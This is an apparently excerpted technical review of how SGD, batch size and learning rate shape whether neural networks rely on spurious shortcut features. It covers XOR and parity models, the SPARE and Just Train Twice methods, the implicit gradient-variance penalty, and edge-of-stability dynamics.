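The proof by Shah and colleagues covers a handful of steps. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar follow a network for as long as it would need to learn the core feature if there were no shortcut. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. The third value is the shortcut and equals the label with probability 1−ρ. The remaining values are random. Neither of the first two values correlates with the label on its own, whereas the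 network can read the shortcut with a single weight.

The network has p hidden units and computes

f(x) = (1/p) · Σ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x).

SGD trains the input weights wⱼ and the output weights aⱼ together on the logistic loss, with new examples in every batch. All weights start small, so at first every output is near zero and every example counts about equally in the gradient.

Training begins with a short phase of sign alignment. The expected gradient pushes a unit's shortcut weight toward the sign of its output weight a, with a force proportional to |a|·(½ − ρ). The two signs initially disagree in about half of the units, but the shortcut weight starts out smaller than a by a factor of about √d, so it soon crosses zero.

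Once the signs agree, the two weights reinforce each other and the shortcut weight grows exponentially. The weights on the XOR feature grow at a comparable rate but fall behind because their initial gradient is weaker by a factor of about √d. After roughly log log d / η steps, the output has the same sign as the shortcut on almost every input. Majority margins are positive, and minority margins are negative by about the same amount.

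Most of the run belongs to a third phase, in which these margins suppress the core feature. Let γ be their average size and σ the sigmoid function. Each step changes the shortcut weight by an amount proportional to

η · (shortcut weight) · (1 − ρ − σ(γ)).

While γ is small, σ(γ) is near ½ and growth stays exponential. At γ = 4, 1 − σ(γ) is 0.018, so growth has nearly stopped. The bound on the growth of the XOR weights contains the factor exp(−γ), so the core feature can grow less when the shortcut margin is larger. Minority examples still have almost full gradient weight, but when ρ is tiny there are too few of them to have much effect.

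The theorem states that after about log(d)/η steps, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on majority examples and at most d^(−C) on minority examples, for a large constant C. As d grows, these tend to 1 and 0. According to earlier work that LaBonte and Muthukumar build on, the same kind of network learns XOR from only slightly more than d examples when there is no shortcut. With certain initial weights, their own result uses about as many examples, but the network learns only the shortcut.

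The proof requires a learning rate η well below 1/(log d)³, a minority share ρ well below 1/log d, and a batch size b well above d·(log d)⁶/θ², where θ is the size of the initial weights. With d = 100 and θ = 0.01, as in the paper's simulations, b would have to be well above nine billion examples. The simulations used batches of only 5,000 and a learning rate of 0.05, also above the proof's limit, yet went through the same phases, so the mechanism probably holds well beyond the conditions of the proof. Batches as large as the proof requires average away the noise in SGD, making each step almost identical to a full-gradient step. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether small batches or long steps would interrupt the suppression.

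### When the core feature catches up

If ρ stays constant as d grows, the shortcut weight can't keep growing. The growth formula reaches zero when σ(γ) = 1−ρ, or equivalently when the margin γ is ln((1−ρ)/ρ), as in the starvation calculation. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that training overshoots this point, after which the shortcut weight shrinks and the network can then learn the XOR feature. In simulations with ten hidden units and a large enough ρ, several units switched to XOR around step 500, while others kept the shortcut.

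Their theory for this case is preliminary. It describes a single idealised unit whose shortcut weight has settled, and ignores the effect of the growing XOR weight on the margins. The XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2ρ(1−ρ) · ln((1−ρ)/ρ).

The first factor is again the average gradient weight that the shortcut leaves over. If the XOR weight starts at 0.001, it takes about 4.6 times as long to overtake the shortcut at ρ = 0.01 as at ρ = 0.1, and about 31 times as long at ρ = 0.001. In this model, a strong spurious correlation delays learning of the core feature but doesn't prevent it.

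Experiments by Qiu and colleagues support this for a wider range of features. They used parities, which are products of ±1 values, and the number of values multiplied is the parity's degree. XOR is a parity of degree two with its sign reversed, and parities of higher degree are much harder to learn. For a shortcut of degree s and a core feature of degree c among n input values, their formulas give the shortcut an initial gradient larger by a factor of about (1−2ρ)·n^((c−s)/2). The √d head start in the XOR model fits this pattern. Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. As the correlation strengthened, learning time hardly changed up to a threshold and then rose steeply. Even with ρ as low as 0.01, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

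The network also kept the shortcut at high correlations, even with regularisation. At a weaker correlation, ρ = 0.4, it partly forgot the shortcut while learning the core feature. Qiu and colleagues explain this by the loss, which is lowest at a positive shortcut margin as long as the core margin is finite, as in the four-point model. As the core margin grows without limit, the best shortcut margin falls to half of where it started, which is its value in the four-point model. They write that it goes to zero, but that seems to be a mistake. The correction strengthens their explanation, because keeping the shortcut lowers the loss even when the core margin is very large.

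As in the XOR simulations, the core and shortcut features ended up in largely separate units. This would help explain why refitting only the last layer can reduce reliance on a shortcut.

In both papers, the networks mostly train on an endless supply of new examples, which they cannot memorise. A network trained on a fixed set can memorise the minority examples, which then stop contributing the gradient that would let the core feature catch up. Qiu and colleagues found that, on data sets of limited size, slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse final performance.

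### Using early errors to find the minority

If a network learns the shortcut first, its early mistakes should be mostly on minority examples. Just Train Twice and similar methods depend on this, so their first model must have learned the shortcut but not yet learned the core feature or memorised the exceptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that the first two phases of their analysis set a minimum training time for that model, because its errors before then may not correspond to the minority examples.

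Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, give conditions under which the groups separate. Early in training, a wide two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model, and each feature's contribution to its output grows in proportion to time. For the core feature, the growth rate is proportional to the squared length of the feature vector times the number of examples in the class. For the shortcut, the squared length is instead multiplied by the number of examples in the class that have the shortcut minus the number in the other class that have it. For landbirds in Waterbirds, these multipliers are 3,682 for the bird and 3,498 − 56 = 3,442 for the land background. By this formula, the background's contribution grows faster if its squared length is more than 7% above that of the bird.

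A later result shows that when the linear approximation has converged, the shortcut almost alone determines the output on majority examples if it varies much less from image to image, relative to its strength, than the core feature does. Simplicity here means low noise rather than a decision boundary with few pieces. The proofs use squared error, so a network can learn the shortcut first even without cross-entropy.

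The resulting method, SPARE (separate early and resample), clusters the examples of each class by the network's output after one or two epochs, then samples more often from the small clusters. Yang and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies in per cent. UrbanCars is a set of car images with two shortcuts, the background and a second object.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
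|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0 | 62.6 | 47.7 | 28.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.5 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 55.8 |
| SPARE | 83.0 | 91.6 | 90.3 | 76.9 |

Better detection may account for only part of SPARE's lead over Just Train Twice. When Just Train Twice used SPARE's groups but kept its own way of adding copies of minority examples, it reached 86.2% on Waterbirds. That is 3.1 points above its usual result, a gain within the spread between runs. The remaining 5.4 points of the lead come from SPARE's sampling. But mistakes in detection can reduce accuracy. On a subset of ImageNet in which green leaves are a shortcut for insects, Just Train Twice found 82.6% of the minority and lowered accuracy on minority insects from 91.7% to 75.0%, while SPARE found 92.8% and raised accuracy to 92.9%.

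Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks make methods that infer the minority group look better than they are, because the shortcuts in these benchmarks are far simpler than the core features. They also tested staircase functions, which add up parities of increasing degree, so that learning the easy terms helps with the hard ones. When the core feature and the shortcut were both staircase functions, the network learned them at the same time. They scored each method by the number of examples in both the inferred and the true minority, divided by the number in at least one of the two. Just Train Twice and SPARE both scored below 0.5 on the staircase data and on a harder set of paired images, and retraining with the inferred groups did not improve worst-group accuracy.

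When group labels are available, the order of learning suggests intervening before the network comes to rely on the shortcut. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, analyse a convolutional network in which each feature grows at a rate proportional to the square of its current size, so a small lead widens fast. The network comes to rely on the shortcut if the shortcut's strength β_s and the core feature's strength β_c satisfy β_c³ < (1−2ρ)·β_s³. At ρ = 0.05, a shortcut about 4% stronger than the core feature is enough. With balanced groups (ρ = ½), the shortcut's gradient is zero from the start. Deng and colleagues therefore train on a small balanced subset first and add the rest of the data gradually.

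Methods without group labels depend on the first model's bias to detect minority-group examples. A learning rate or batch size that weakened the model's reliance on the shortcut should therefore also make its early errors less useful for identifying those examples.

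## The penalty that mini-batch noise adds to the loss

The effects described so far would favour shortcuts even if training followed a smooth path down the loss. Theorists calculate how finite steps and random batches bias this path by looking for a modified loss, a slightly altered training loss whose smooth descent path passes close to the points that the actual steps reach. For SGD, the modified loss includes a penalty on differences between the batches' gradients. In simple models, this penalty is larger for a classifier that relies on a shortcut.

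### The bias of a finite step

The idealised smooth path is gradient flow, dw/dt = −∇C(w), where C is the average loss over the training set. Gradient flow adjusts its direction at every instant, whereas GD keeps the same direction for a whole step. Write H for the matrix of second derivatives of C. In a time η, gradient flow moves from w to

w − η∇C + (η²/2)·H∇C,

leaving out terms of order η³. GD moves to w − η∇C. The difference is (η²/2)·H∇C, and since H∇C is half the gradient of ‖∇C‖², an extra term in the loss can account for it. GD therefore stays close to gradient flow on

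C_GD = C + (η/4)·‖∇C‖².

Barrett and Dherin prove that one GD step differs from this modified flow by order η³, compared with order η² for flow on the original loss. For example, with C = w²/2, a starting point of w = 1 and η = 0.2, one GD step reaches 0.8. In the same time, flow on C reaches 0.819 and flow on C_GD reaches 0.803.

The added term is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it doesn't move the minima of the loss. Barrett and Dherin point out that it also doesn't help GD escape from a local minimum. It can, however, change which of many equally good solutions training reaches. They illustrate this with the model f(x) = a·c·x, fitted to a single example by squared error. Every pair of weights with the right product a·c fits perfectly. At a given loss, the penalty is proportional to a² + c², and in their runs larger learning rates led to solutions with smaller a² + c².

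### Shuffled batches and the variance term

Smith, Dherin and colleagues extend the calculation to SGD in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They assume that SGD shuffles the training set and uses every example once per epoch, as is usual.

Two batches are enough to show the idea. Let g₁ and g₂ be their gradients at the starting point and H₁ and H₂ their second-derivative matrices. After a step on the first batch, the gradient of the second has changed to about g₂ − ηH₂g₁, so the epoch ends at

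w − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²·H₂g₁.

Averaging this with the result of the opposite order turns the last term into (η²/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂). Gradient flow on the full loss for the same time, 2η, has (η²/2)(H₁g₁ + H₁g₂ + H₂g₁ + H₂g₂) in its place. SGD lacks the terms H₁g₁ and H₂g₂ because, within an epoch, each batch's gradient responds to the step taken on the other batch but never to its own. As before, these missing terms amount to a penalty on squared gradients. With m batches in an epoch, the average end point of SGD lies close to gradient flow on

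C_SGD = C + (η/4)·(1/m)·Σ‖∇Cₖ‖²,

where Cₖ is the loss on batch k. A mean of squares is the square of the mean plus the variance, so this equals

C_SGD = C + (η/4)·‖∇C‖² + (η/4)·(1/m)·Σ‖∇Cₖ − ∇C‖².

The middle term is the GD penalty again, and the last is the gradient-variance penalty. Averaged over all ways of dividing N examples into batches of size b, the variance penalty is

((N−b)/(N−1)) · (η/4b) · Γ,

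where Γ is the mean squared distance between the gradient of a single example and the full gradient. The penalty is zero when b = N, and for N much larger than b it scales as η/b. Halving the batch size therefore strengthens it as much as doubling the learning rate, while the GD penalty depends only on η.

A single SGD step has the same average as a GD step, so the variance penalty must come from how steps combine under shuffling. If SGD instead drew each batch independently from the whole training set, the average of H₂g₁ would be H∇C, and only the GD penalty would affect the average path at this order. Noise would then act through the scatter of individual runs, which much of the earlier theory modelled as random motion with a "temperature" of η/b.

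*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives a more informal explanation, using a data set where only some of the dogs, and no other animals, stand in snow. A batch without such a dog does not reinforce the link between dogs and snow, and with a large enough learning rate such batches move the network away from it. But other batches contain more than their share of dogs in snow, and to first order the effects of the two kinds of batch cancel. The explanation also suits a rare shortcut better than a common one. In Waterbirds, almost every batch contains birds on their usual background, while the minority examples appear in only some batches.

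### Why a shortcut makes batches disagree

In the four-point model, all majority examples have the same gradient, and so do all minority examples. A batch's gradient then depends only on its own minority share, ρₖ, and differs from the full gradient by (ρₖ − ρ) times the gap between the minority and majority gradients. The variance penalty is therefore

(η/4) · Var(ρₖ) · f, with f = ‖g_min − g_maj‖².

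For batches much smaller than the training set, Var(ρₖ) is about ρ(1−ρ)/b. With ρ = 0.05 and b = 8, two thirds of batches contain no minority example. In the others, ρₖ is at least 0.125. With b = 256, ρₖ is usually within 0.014 of 0.05.

Under the exponential loss, the majority gradient is −exp(−w_y − B·w_z)·(1, B) and the minority gradient is −exp(−w_y + B·w_z)·(1, −B). Subtracting and squaring gives

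f = 4·exp(−2w_y)·[sinh²(B·w_z) + B²·cosh²(B·w_z)],

where sinh(s) and cosh(s) are half the difference and half the sum of exp(s) and exp(−s). Both squares grow as w_z moves away from zero, so f falls as the shortcut weight shrinks. It also falls by a factor of about 7.4 for every unit of core weight. A classifier that relies on the shortcut gives majority examples small gradients and minority examples large ones, so a batch's gradient depends heavily on how many minority examples it happens to contain.

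The next table compares the shortcut weight that minimises the loss with a shortcut weight of zero, for B = 2, w_y = 2, ρ = 0.05 and η = 0.1.

| Shortcut weight | f | Training loss C | Variance penalty, b = 8 | Variance penalty, b = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B·w_z = 1.47 | 1.85 | 0.059 | 0.00027 | 0.000009 |
| w_z = 0 | 0.29 | 0.135 | 0.00004 | 0.000001 |

The penalty is about six times larger with the shortcut than without it, and 32 times larger at b = 8 than at b = 256. But using the shortcut lowers the loss, before the penalty is added, by 0.076, which is more than 300 times the resulting increase in the penalty at b = 8. With w_y fixed, the penalty lowers the best shortcut weight by only about 0.6%, so mini-batch noise reduces reliance on the shortcut only slightly in this example.

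The penalty also acts on the core weight, w_y. At zero weights, the penalty's gradient has no spurious component, so it initially makes w_y grow faster (by about 0.5% in this example at b = 8). *On the Potential of the Four-Point Model* reports that the model can account for faster learning of the core feature with small batches. The penalty's effect on w_y is one possible reason, though it is small in this example.

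### Opposite effects of GD and SGD

Mirzaie and colleagues build their theory on this decomposition. They prove that when ρ is below one third and both B and the training set are large enough, the GD penalty raises the optimal shortcut weight by at least a constant times η·√(ρ(1−ρ)), up to terms of order η². The SGD penalty can lower this weight, and is guaranteed to do so when b is at most of order B/(ρ(1−ρ)), ignoring logarithmic factors.

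The loss in the four-point model has no finite minimum, because increasing the core weight w_y always lowers it, so any claim about the optimum needs a constraint. If w_y is fixed, which is the obvious choice, the GD penalty has no first-order effect on the shortcut weight w_z. At the best w_z, the spurious component of the gradient is zero and the core component is at its smallest, so a slight change in w_z barely changes the squared gradient.

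The GD result does appear if the sum w_y + w_z is fixed instead, so that any weight on the shortcut comes out of the core weight. This lowers the best w_z a little, from 0.147 to 0.137 for B = 10 and ρ = 0.05. The gradient now has a spurious component left over, which shrinks as w_z rises, and so a penalty on large gradients pushes w_z up. (Fixing the length of the weight vector also gives an upward push, but a weaker one when w_z is small compared with w_y.) A short calculation, separate from the proof by Mirzaie and colleagues, gives the combined effect of the two penalties for large B:

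change in w_z ≈ η·exp(−w_y)·[√(ρ(1−ρ)) − (B/b)·(1−2ρ)/(4√(ρ(1−ρ)))].

The first term in the brackets comes from the GD penalty and the second from the variance penalty. Their sum is negative when

b < B(1−2ρ)/(4ρ(1−ρ)),

which has the same dependence on B and ρ as the published bound. The learning rate cancels out of this condition. In this model, then, the batch size determines whether the finite-step penalties increase or reduce reliance on the shortcut, and the learning rate determines by how much. Raising η would help with small batches and do slight harm with large ones.

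For B = 10, ρ = 0.05, η = 0.1 and w_y = 2, full-batch GD raises the best shortcut weight by about 2%. SGD with b = 256 raises it almost as much, but SGD with b = 8 lowers it by about 10%. Without the large-B approximation, the batch size at which the effect changes sign is about 43 for B = 10 but only about 6 for B = 2, so at B = 2 even SGD with b = 8 would slightly increase the reliance on the shortcut.

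The bound allows larger batches when the shortcut is stronger, since B/(ρ(1−ρ)) grows as ρ falls or B rises. At B = 10, the sign changes at about b = 9 for ρ = 0.2 and about b = 225 for ρ = 0.01. A rarer minority makes ρₖ vary less, but it also leads the classifier to put more weight on the shortcut, which enlarges the minority gradient and so the differences between batch gradients. The bound does not imply that strong shortcuts are easier to deal with, because it concerns the direction in which the penalties move w_z, and w_z starts out larger when the shortcut is stronger. An online summary of the paper wrongly states that stronger shortcuts require smaller batches. It also prints the variance term of the SGD theorem with √(ρ(1−ρ)) as a factor instead of a divisor, which is probably a slip, since ρ would then drop out of the bound altogether.

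Mirzaie and colleagues also give a more general argument than the four-point model, comparing a solution that works for all groups with one that relies on the shortcut. If the majority and minority gradients are closer together in the first, SGD's modified loss favours the first more than the original loss does. The condition seems reasonable, but two things limit what it implies for a real network. First, Γ also includes differences between gradients within a group, and reducing these might have little to do with the shortcut. Second, once a network has memorised its minority examples, their gradients are close to zero, like those of the majority. The variance penalty is then close to zero too, so it can't distinguish this network from one that has learned the core feature. The penalty has to act earlier, while the minority examples still have large losses.

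The penalties' effect also fades in the four-point model, because they fall as exp(−2w_y) while the loss falls only as exp(−w_y). At w_y = 5, their effect on the best shortcut weight is about 20 times smaller than at w_y = 2.

### Weights on irrelevant inputs

The finding of Beneventano and colleagues that SGD shrinks weights on irrelevant inputs also involves the ratio η/b. They prove it for deep linear networks with squared error, assuming that the irrelevant inputs are uncorrelated with the relevant ones. On average, one GD step multiplies a first-layer weight on an irrelevant input xⱼ by

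1 − η·a·E[xⱼ²],

and one SGD step multiplies it by

1 − η·a·E[xⱼ²] − (η²/2b)·a²·c².

Here a depends on the later layers and c on the fourth moment of the irrelevant inputs. If a and c are both 1 and η = 0.1, the extra term alone would take 1,600 steps to shrink the weight to 37% of its starting value at b = 8, and about 51,000 steps at b = 256.

GD can fail to remove these weights. Once the later layers ignore a hidden unit, a is zero for that unit and its first-layer weights stop changing. SGD often goes through a second phase after fitting the target, in which it keeps oscillating around the set of solutions, for instance because some labels are wrong. The oscillation gradually moves it toward a solution without the irrelevant weights. In a simple two-layer case, this takes a number of steps proportional to b/η², so a tenfold smaller learning rate requires a hundred times as many steps.

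Shortcuts fall outside the theorem, because they usually correlate with the core feature and the training loss actively supports their weights.

### Tests of the penalty in networks

If the penalty explains why small batches and large steps help, then explicitly adding it to the loss should give the same benefit when training with small steps. Smith and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a Wide-ResNet, a wider version of a common image network. They trained at b = 32 for 6,400 epochs without momentum, and added λ/4 times the mean squared batch gradient to the loss.

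At a learning rate of 2⁻⁹ (about 0.002), the explicit penalty clearly raised test accuracy. The best value of λ was 2⁻⁶, which was also the best learning rate for the ordinary loss, as expected if the learning rate acts as the coefficient of a hidden penalty. With the ordinary loss, the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy was 16 times the one that gave the best training accuracy, but with the penalty included, the same learning rate was best for both. Test accuracy also stayed about the same across batch sizes when either η/b or λ/b was held constant, provided the batches were not too large.

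Smith and colleagues then tested the rival explanation based on temperature. They took n consecutive steps of length η/n on each batch, which leaves the noise unchanged to first order but divides the penalty by n. Test accuracy fell from 93.5% with ordinary SGD to 88.8% with n = 16, even though the second network received 16 times as many updates. Temperature alone can't explain the drop, at least for this network. However, any other benefit of long steps would shrink in the same way, so the test does not isolate the effect of the gradient penalty.

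*Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD* compares several quantities that small-batch training might regularise. The experiments use large batches, divide each into smaller "micro-batches" and add a penalty averaged over these. Penalising the squared size of the micro-batch gradients recovered the test accuracy of small-batch training, as did penalising the trace of the Fisher information matrix, a related measure of the size of single-example gradients. Penalising the Jacobian, the derivatives of the network's outputs, did not recover it. The benefit disappeared as the micro-batches approached the size of the full batch, as expected if it depends on differences between small-batch gradients.

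The same paper warns that positive findings on CIFAR-10 often reverse on other data sets such as CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten. Smith and colleagues' results also call for caution, because their main experiments were on CIFAR-10. Both papers measure ordinary test accuracy, so they support the existence of the penalty but not its effect on shortcuts.

### Limits of the small-step expansion

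The derivation for SGD expands a whole epoch in powers of mη, or Nη/b, and keeps only the first two. Smith and colleagues call the assumption that this number is small "an extreme approximation", and in their experiments it is far from small. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so Nη/b is about 24 at b = 32 and the best learning rate, and about 3 even in the runs with small steps. The penalty still predicted the results well, so the formula may hold beyond the conditions its derivation assumes, though the derivation doesn't explain why.

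The four-point example has the same problem. If it had as many training examples as Waterbirds, Nη/b would be about 60 at b = 8 and η = 0.1. Bringing it down to 0.1, where the expansion is clearly accurate, would require a learning rate 600 times smaller, and the 10% reduction in the shortcut weight would shrink to a negligible amount, less than 0.02%. The expansion is unproven at learning rates large enough for the effect to be useful. The theorems of Mirzaie and colleagues add to the problem because they require a large training set, and Nη/b grows with N.

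The penalty also depends on training repeatedly on a fixed data set. If every batch contains new examples, the batches are independent draws from the population, and the average path has no variance penalty relative to the population loss at this order. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) reports results consistent with this for training that uses each example only once. In its experiments on images and text, small batches did not lead to a better kind of solution, and the benefits of noise were purely computational. The network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* is also trained on new examples in every batch, so its reliance on the shortcut is not evidence against the penalty.

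The expansion fails completely when steps are long enough to make training unstable. For a loss of C = a·w²/2, GD multiplies w by 1 − ηa at every step. At ηa = 2.5 that factor is −1.5, so w changes sign at every step and its magnitude grows without limit. Over the time of one step, gradient flow on C_GD multiplies w by 0.004, so w converges smoothly and rapidly to zero. Smith and colleagues note that the series behind the modified loss does not converge at such learning rates, and they leave open whether oscillations contribute to the benefits of SGD.

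Real training may often take place near this boundary. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) studies networks trained with SGD on CIFAR-10 images and proves that oscillations become unstable once Batch Sharpness, a measure of the curvature of the batch losses, exceeds 2/η. It also argues that SGD behaves qualitatively differently from GD with artificial noise added, so theories of noisy GD can be misleading when applied to SGD. Near the boundary, a large learning rate can change what a network learns through oscillations, an effect that a modified loss based on small steps leaves out.

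## How large learning rates can break reliance on a shortcut

Barsbey and colleagues propose another way a large learning rate can reduce reliance on a shortcut. In their account, large steps make a network overconfident while it still follows the shortcut. The minority examples, which the network gets wrong, then dominate the loss and push it away from the shortcut. This mechanism does not depend on small steps or on differences between batches.

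### Confident mistakes

Early in training, a network that has learned only the shortcut classifies majority examples correctly and minority examples incorrectly. Barsbey and colleagues, citing earlier research, say that large steps tend to make the network's weights and outputs grow fast. Larger outputs mean more confidence in both right and wrong predictions. As confidence rises, the cross-entropy loss on a correct prediction shrinks exponentially, while the loss on a wrong one grows roughly in proportion to the output.

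Proposition 1 in their paper states this for two labels. Suppose the network predicts the shortcut's value on every example in a batch, and multiply all its outputs by a factor k. As k grows,

(total minority loss) / (total majority loss) = O(k·exp(αk)) for some α > 0.

The proof assumes that every majority example has a margin of α and every minority example a margin of −β. When the margins are scaled by k, each minority example has a loss of about kβ and each majority example a loss of about exp(−kα). The ratio of total minority loss to total majority loss in the batch is therefore close to k·exp(αk) times a constant that depends on β and the number of examples of each kind.

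Suppose a batch has 5 minority examples with margin −1 and 95 majority examples with margin +1. The table below also gives the sum over the batch of the absolute values of the logit gradient (the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output).

| Scale k | Minority share of the loss | Minority share of the logit gradient | Total logit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 13% | 29.2 |
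| 3 | 77% | 51% | 9.3 |
| 5 | 97.5% | 89% | 5.6 |

The minority's share of the gradient grows mainly because the majority's gradient falls from 25.5 to 0.6, while the minority's own gradient rises only from 3.7 to 5.0. Barsbey and colleagues describe the effect as an implicit reweighting of the data, similar to that of two-stage methods such as Just Train Twice but within a single training run.

The proposition assumes that the outputs grow and doesn't involve the learning rate. Outputs also grow under small learning rates, but more slowly, so the account needs a reason why slow growth doesn't have the same effect.

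### Why small steps lead elsewhere

Part of the answer lies in how far the shortcut margin can grow while the minority examples are still wrong. Consider a classifier with only a shortcut weight, trained with the logistic loss, and call its majority margin γ. One full-batch step changes γ by

ηB²·(1 − ρ − σ(γ)),

where B is again the size of the spurious coordinate and σ the sigmoid function. As in the XOR model, growth stops at γ = ln((1−ρ)/ρ), which is 2.94 for ρ = 0.05. Small steps approach this value from below and never pass it, so the minority supplies at most about 75% of the loss and half of the logit gradient.

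Large steps can overshoot. With ηB² = 10, the first step takes γ from 0 to 4.5, where the minority supplies 96% of the loss and 83% of the gradient. But the next step reduces γ by only 0.39, because the minority is just 5% of the examples and each has a gradient of at most 1. Depth makes the correction stronger. If the shortcut weight is a product of two weights, as in a two-layer network, the gradient of each is multiplied by the other. With B = 1, η = 10 and both weights at 2.12, the margin again starts at 4.5, but one step now takes it to 1.7. Overconfidence can therefore lead to a large correction in a deep network, even though the slope of the loss is bounded.

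Barsbey and colleagues argue that small learning rates let a network keep its shortcut and memorise the exceptions. On this account, once the network has memorised the exceptions, further growth in its outputs only lowers the loss on them.

The evidence for this is indirect but consistent with it. Networks trained with small learning rates reached 100% accuracy on the training set, including the minority examples, and still did worse on unbiased tests. Barsbey and colleagues also kept training a ResNet18 on Colored MNIST until its training loss fell below 0.00001, which corresponds to typical margins of more than 11. Unbiased accuracy barely changed after the network had fitted the training set, at either a small or a large learning rate, so large outputs alone don't help if they develop only after that point.

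To test when a large learning rate matters, Barsbey and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at η = 0.1 and cut the rate to 0.001 after a varying number of steps. They got nearly all of the benefit if they made the cut after step 1,000, which is two epochs at their batch size of 100. CIFAR-10 has no labelled shortcut, so the test shows when large steps matter for accuracy, but not that the gain comes from the network dropping a shortcut.

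### Evidence from inside the networks

If confident mistakes drive the effect, networks should end up more robust when minority examples account for more of their loss. For each run, Barsbey and colleagues recorded the largest share of any batch's loss that came from minority examples during training. Across learning rates, this peak correlated very strongly with unbiased accuracy on several data sets. For a ResNet50 on Colored MNIST, the plotted peaks lie between roughly 0.85 and 0.95. They range from about 0.6 to 0.9 for a ResNet18 on Double MNIST, where the shortcut is a brighter digit beside the one to be classified. The minority therefore supplies most of the loss in some batches even at small learning rates, so the explanation has to depend on how large its share becomes.

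The correlation doesn't establish the cause, since the learning rate might affect both quantities separately. A better test would change the weight of the minority examples while keeping the learning rate fixed. The focal loss comes close to this, because it shrinks the loss on examples that the network already classifies confidently and correctly. Varying its strength produced unbiased accuracies from 68% to 92% on Colored MNIST, about as wide a range as varying the learning rate did. On MNIST-CIFAR, the highest accuracy was 40% with the focal loss, compared with 47% when the learning rate was varied. This kind of reweighting can evidently weaken a shortcut, but large learning rates may have an additional effect.

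Barsbey and colleagues also tracked individual neurons in two ResNet18 networks trained on Colored MNIST, one at η = 0.001 and one at η = 0.1. This report calls a neuron core-dominant (their "class-dominant") if its activation distinguished the digits better than the colours, and shortcut-dominant (their "bias-dominant") otherwise. At η = 0.1, from about step 10 onward, almost all neurons that were core-dominant at a given step were still core-dominant at the end of training, while shortcut-dominant neurons often became core-dominant.

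This asymmetry is weaker evidence than it looks. The final share of core-dominant neurons was 55.4% in one network and 85.9% in the other, presumably the one trained with the larger learning rate. If so, a neuron in that network would finish as core-dominant 86% of the time and shortcut-dominant 14% of the time even if its early type had no bearing on its final one, so only the excess over 86% needs explaining. Barsbey and colleagues make the same comparison and conclude that the final share doesn't fully explain the asymmetry.

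Barsbey and colleagues also trained a fully connected network on Colored MNIST at η = 0.1. During the first 50 steps, a neuron's reliance on colour repeatedly built up and then dropped after a large gradient update. They call these drops resets and write that mistakes on minority examples "presumably" cause them, but they did not trace the updates back to particular examples.

Their Proposition 2 is meant to explain why such updates hit the shortcut and spare the core feature. It treats the network's output as the sum of a core part, a spurious part and a remainder, and concludes that the spurious part's gradient exceeds the core part's by a factor of order exp(αk). Much of this conclusion is built into the assumptions:

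- The network splits cleanly into parts that share no weights, and a single factor k scales all of its outputs.
- The core part has already converged, so minority examples give it no gradient, yet the network as a whole still predicts by the shortcut.
- The spurious part's gradient doesn't vanish on minority examples. The proof needs this but gives only an upper bound.

Under these assumptions, large updates can damage the spurious part but can't help the network learn the core feature, since minority examples have no effect on the core part. Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is an idealisation. They note that Qiu and colleagues assumed the opposite, that the spurious part stays stable, and they justify their own choice by what happens to the neurons.

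### Opposing signals at the edge of stability

A related explanation starts from the curvature of the loss. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch GD and tracked their sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, or the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Sharpness tended to rise during training, which they call progressive sharpening, until it reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate. On a quadratic loss, GD would diverge above that value. The networks instead began to oscillate. Their loss went up and down but fell in the long run, and their sharpness stayed near 2/η.

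This happens routinely in training. When Cohen and colleagues approximated gradient flow for a VGG network (a standard image classifier) on CIFAR-10, the network's sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. Gradient descent would have needed a learning rate below 0.0009 and more than 16,000 steps to finish training without reaching the edge. With a learning rate of 0.16, it finished in 329 steps. When they cut the learning rate of another network that had reached the edge, its sharpness immediately started to rise again, so the higher learning rate had been keeping it from rising.

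Researchers are still studying why training does not diverge at the edge of stability. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, analysed this rigorously for one simple function, and *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) continues the theoretical work. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness is connected to performance on new data.

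Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, looked for the images that caused the oscillations. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch GD, picked out the images whose loss changed most in a single step, and sorted them by eye. They found pairs of groups that shared a prominent feature but pushed the network's weights in opposite directions. In one pair, both groups had a blue sky in the background, but one group showed planes and the other showed other things. Blue sky usually appears with planes, so it is a shortcut for the plane label.

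At first the network balances the two groups. As sharpening continues, small changes in the weights affect all images with sky more and more, and training starts to oscillate, with one step making "plane" more likely for all these images and the next making it less likely. Whenever the network relies on the sky feature, the group it gets wrong has the larger gradient, so overall the updates shrink the feature.

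A toy model with two numbers shows how this could work. Let r be the strength of the sky feature inside the network and c the weight that turns it into a prediction, so that sky adds c·r to the score for "plane". If both groups are the same size, the average logistic loss is lowest at c·r = 0, and its gradients are

- with respect to c: (r/2)·tanh(c·r/2)
- with respect to r: (c/2)·tanh(c·r/2).

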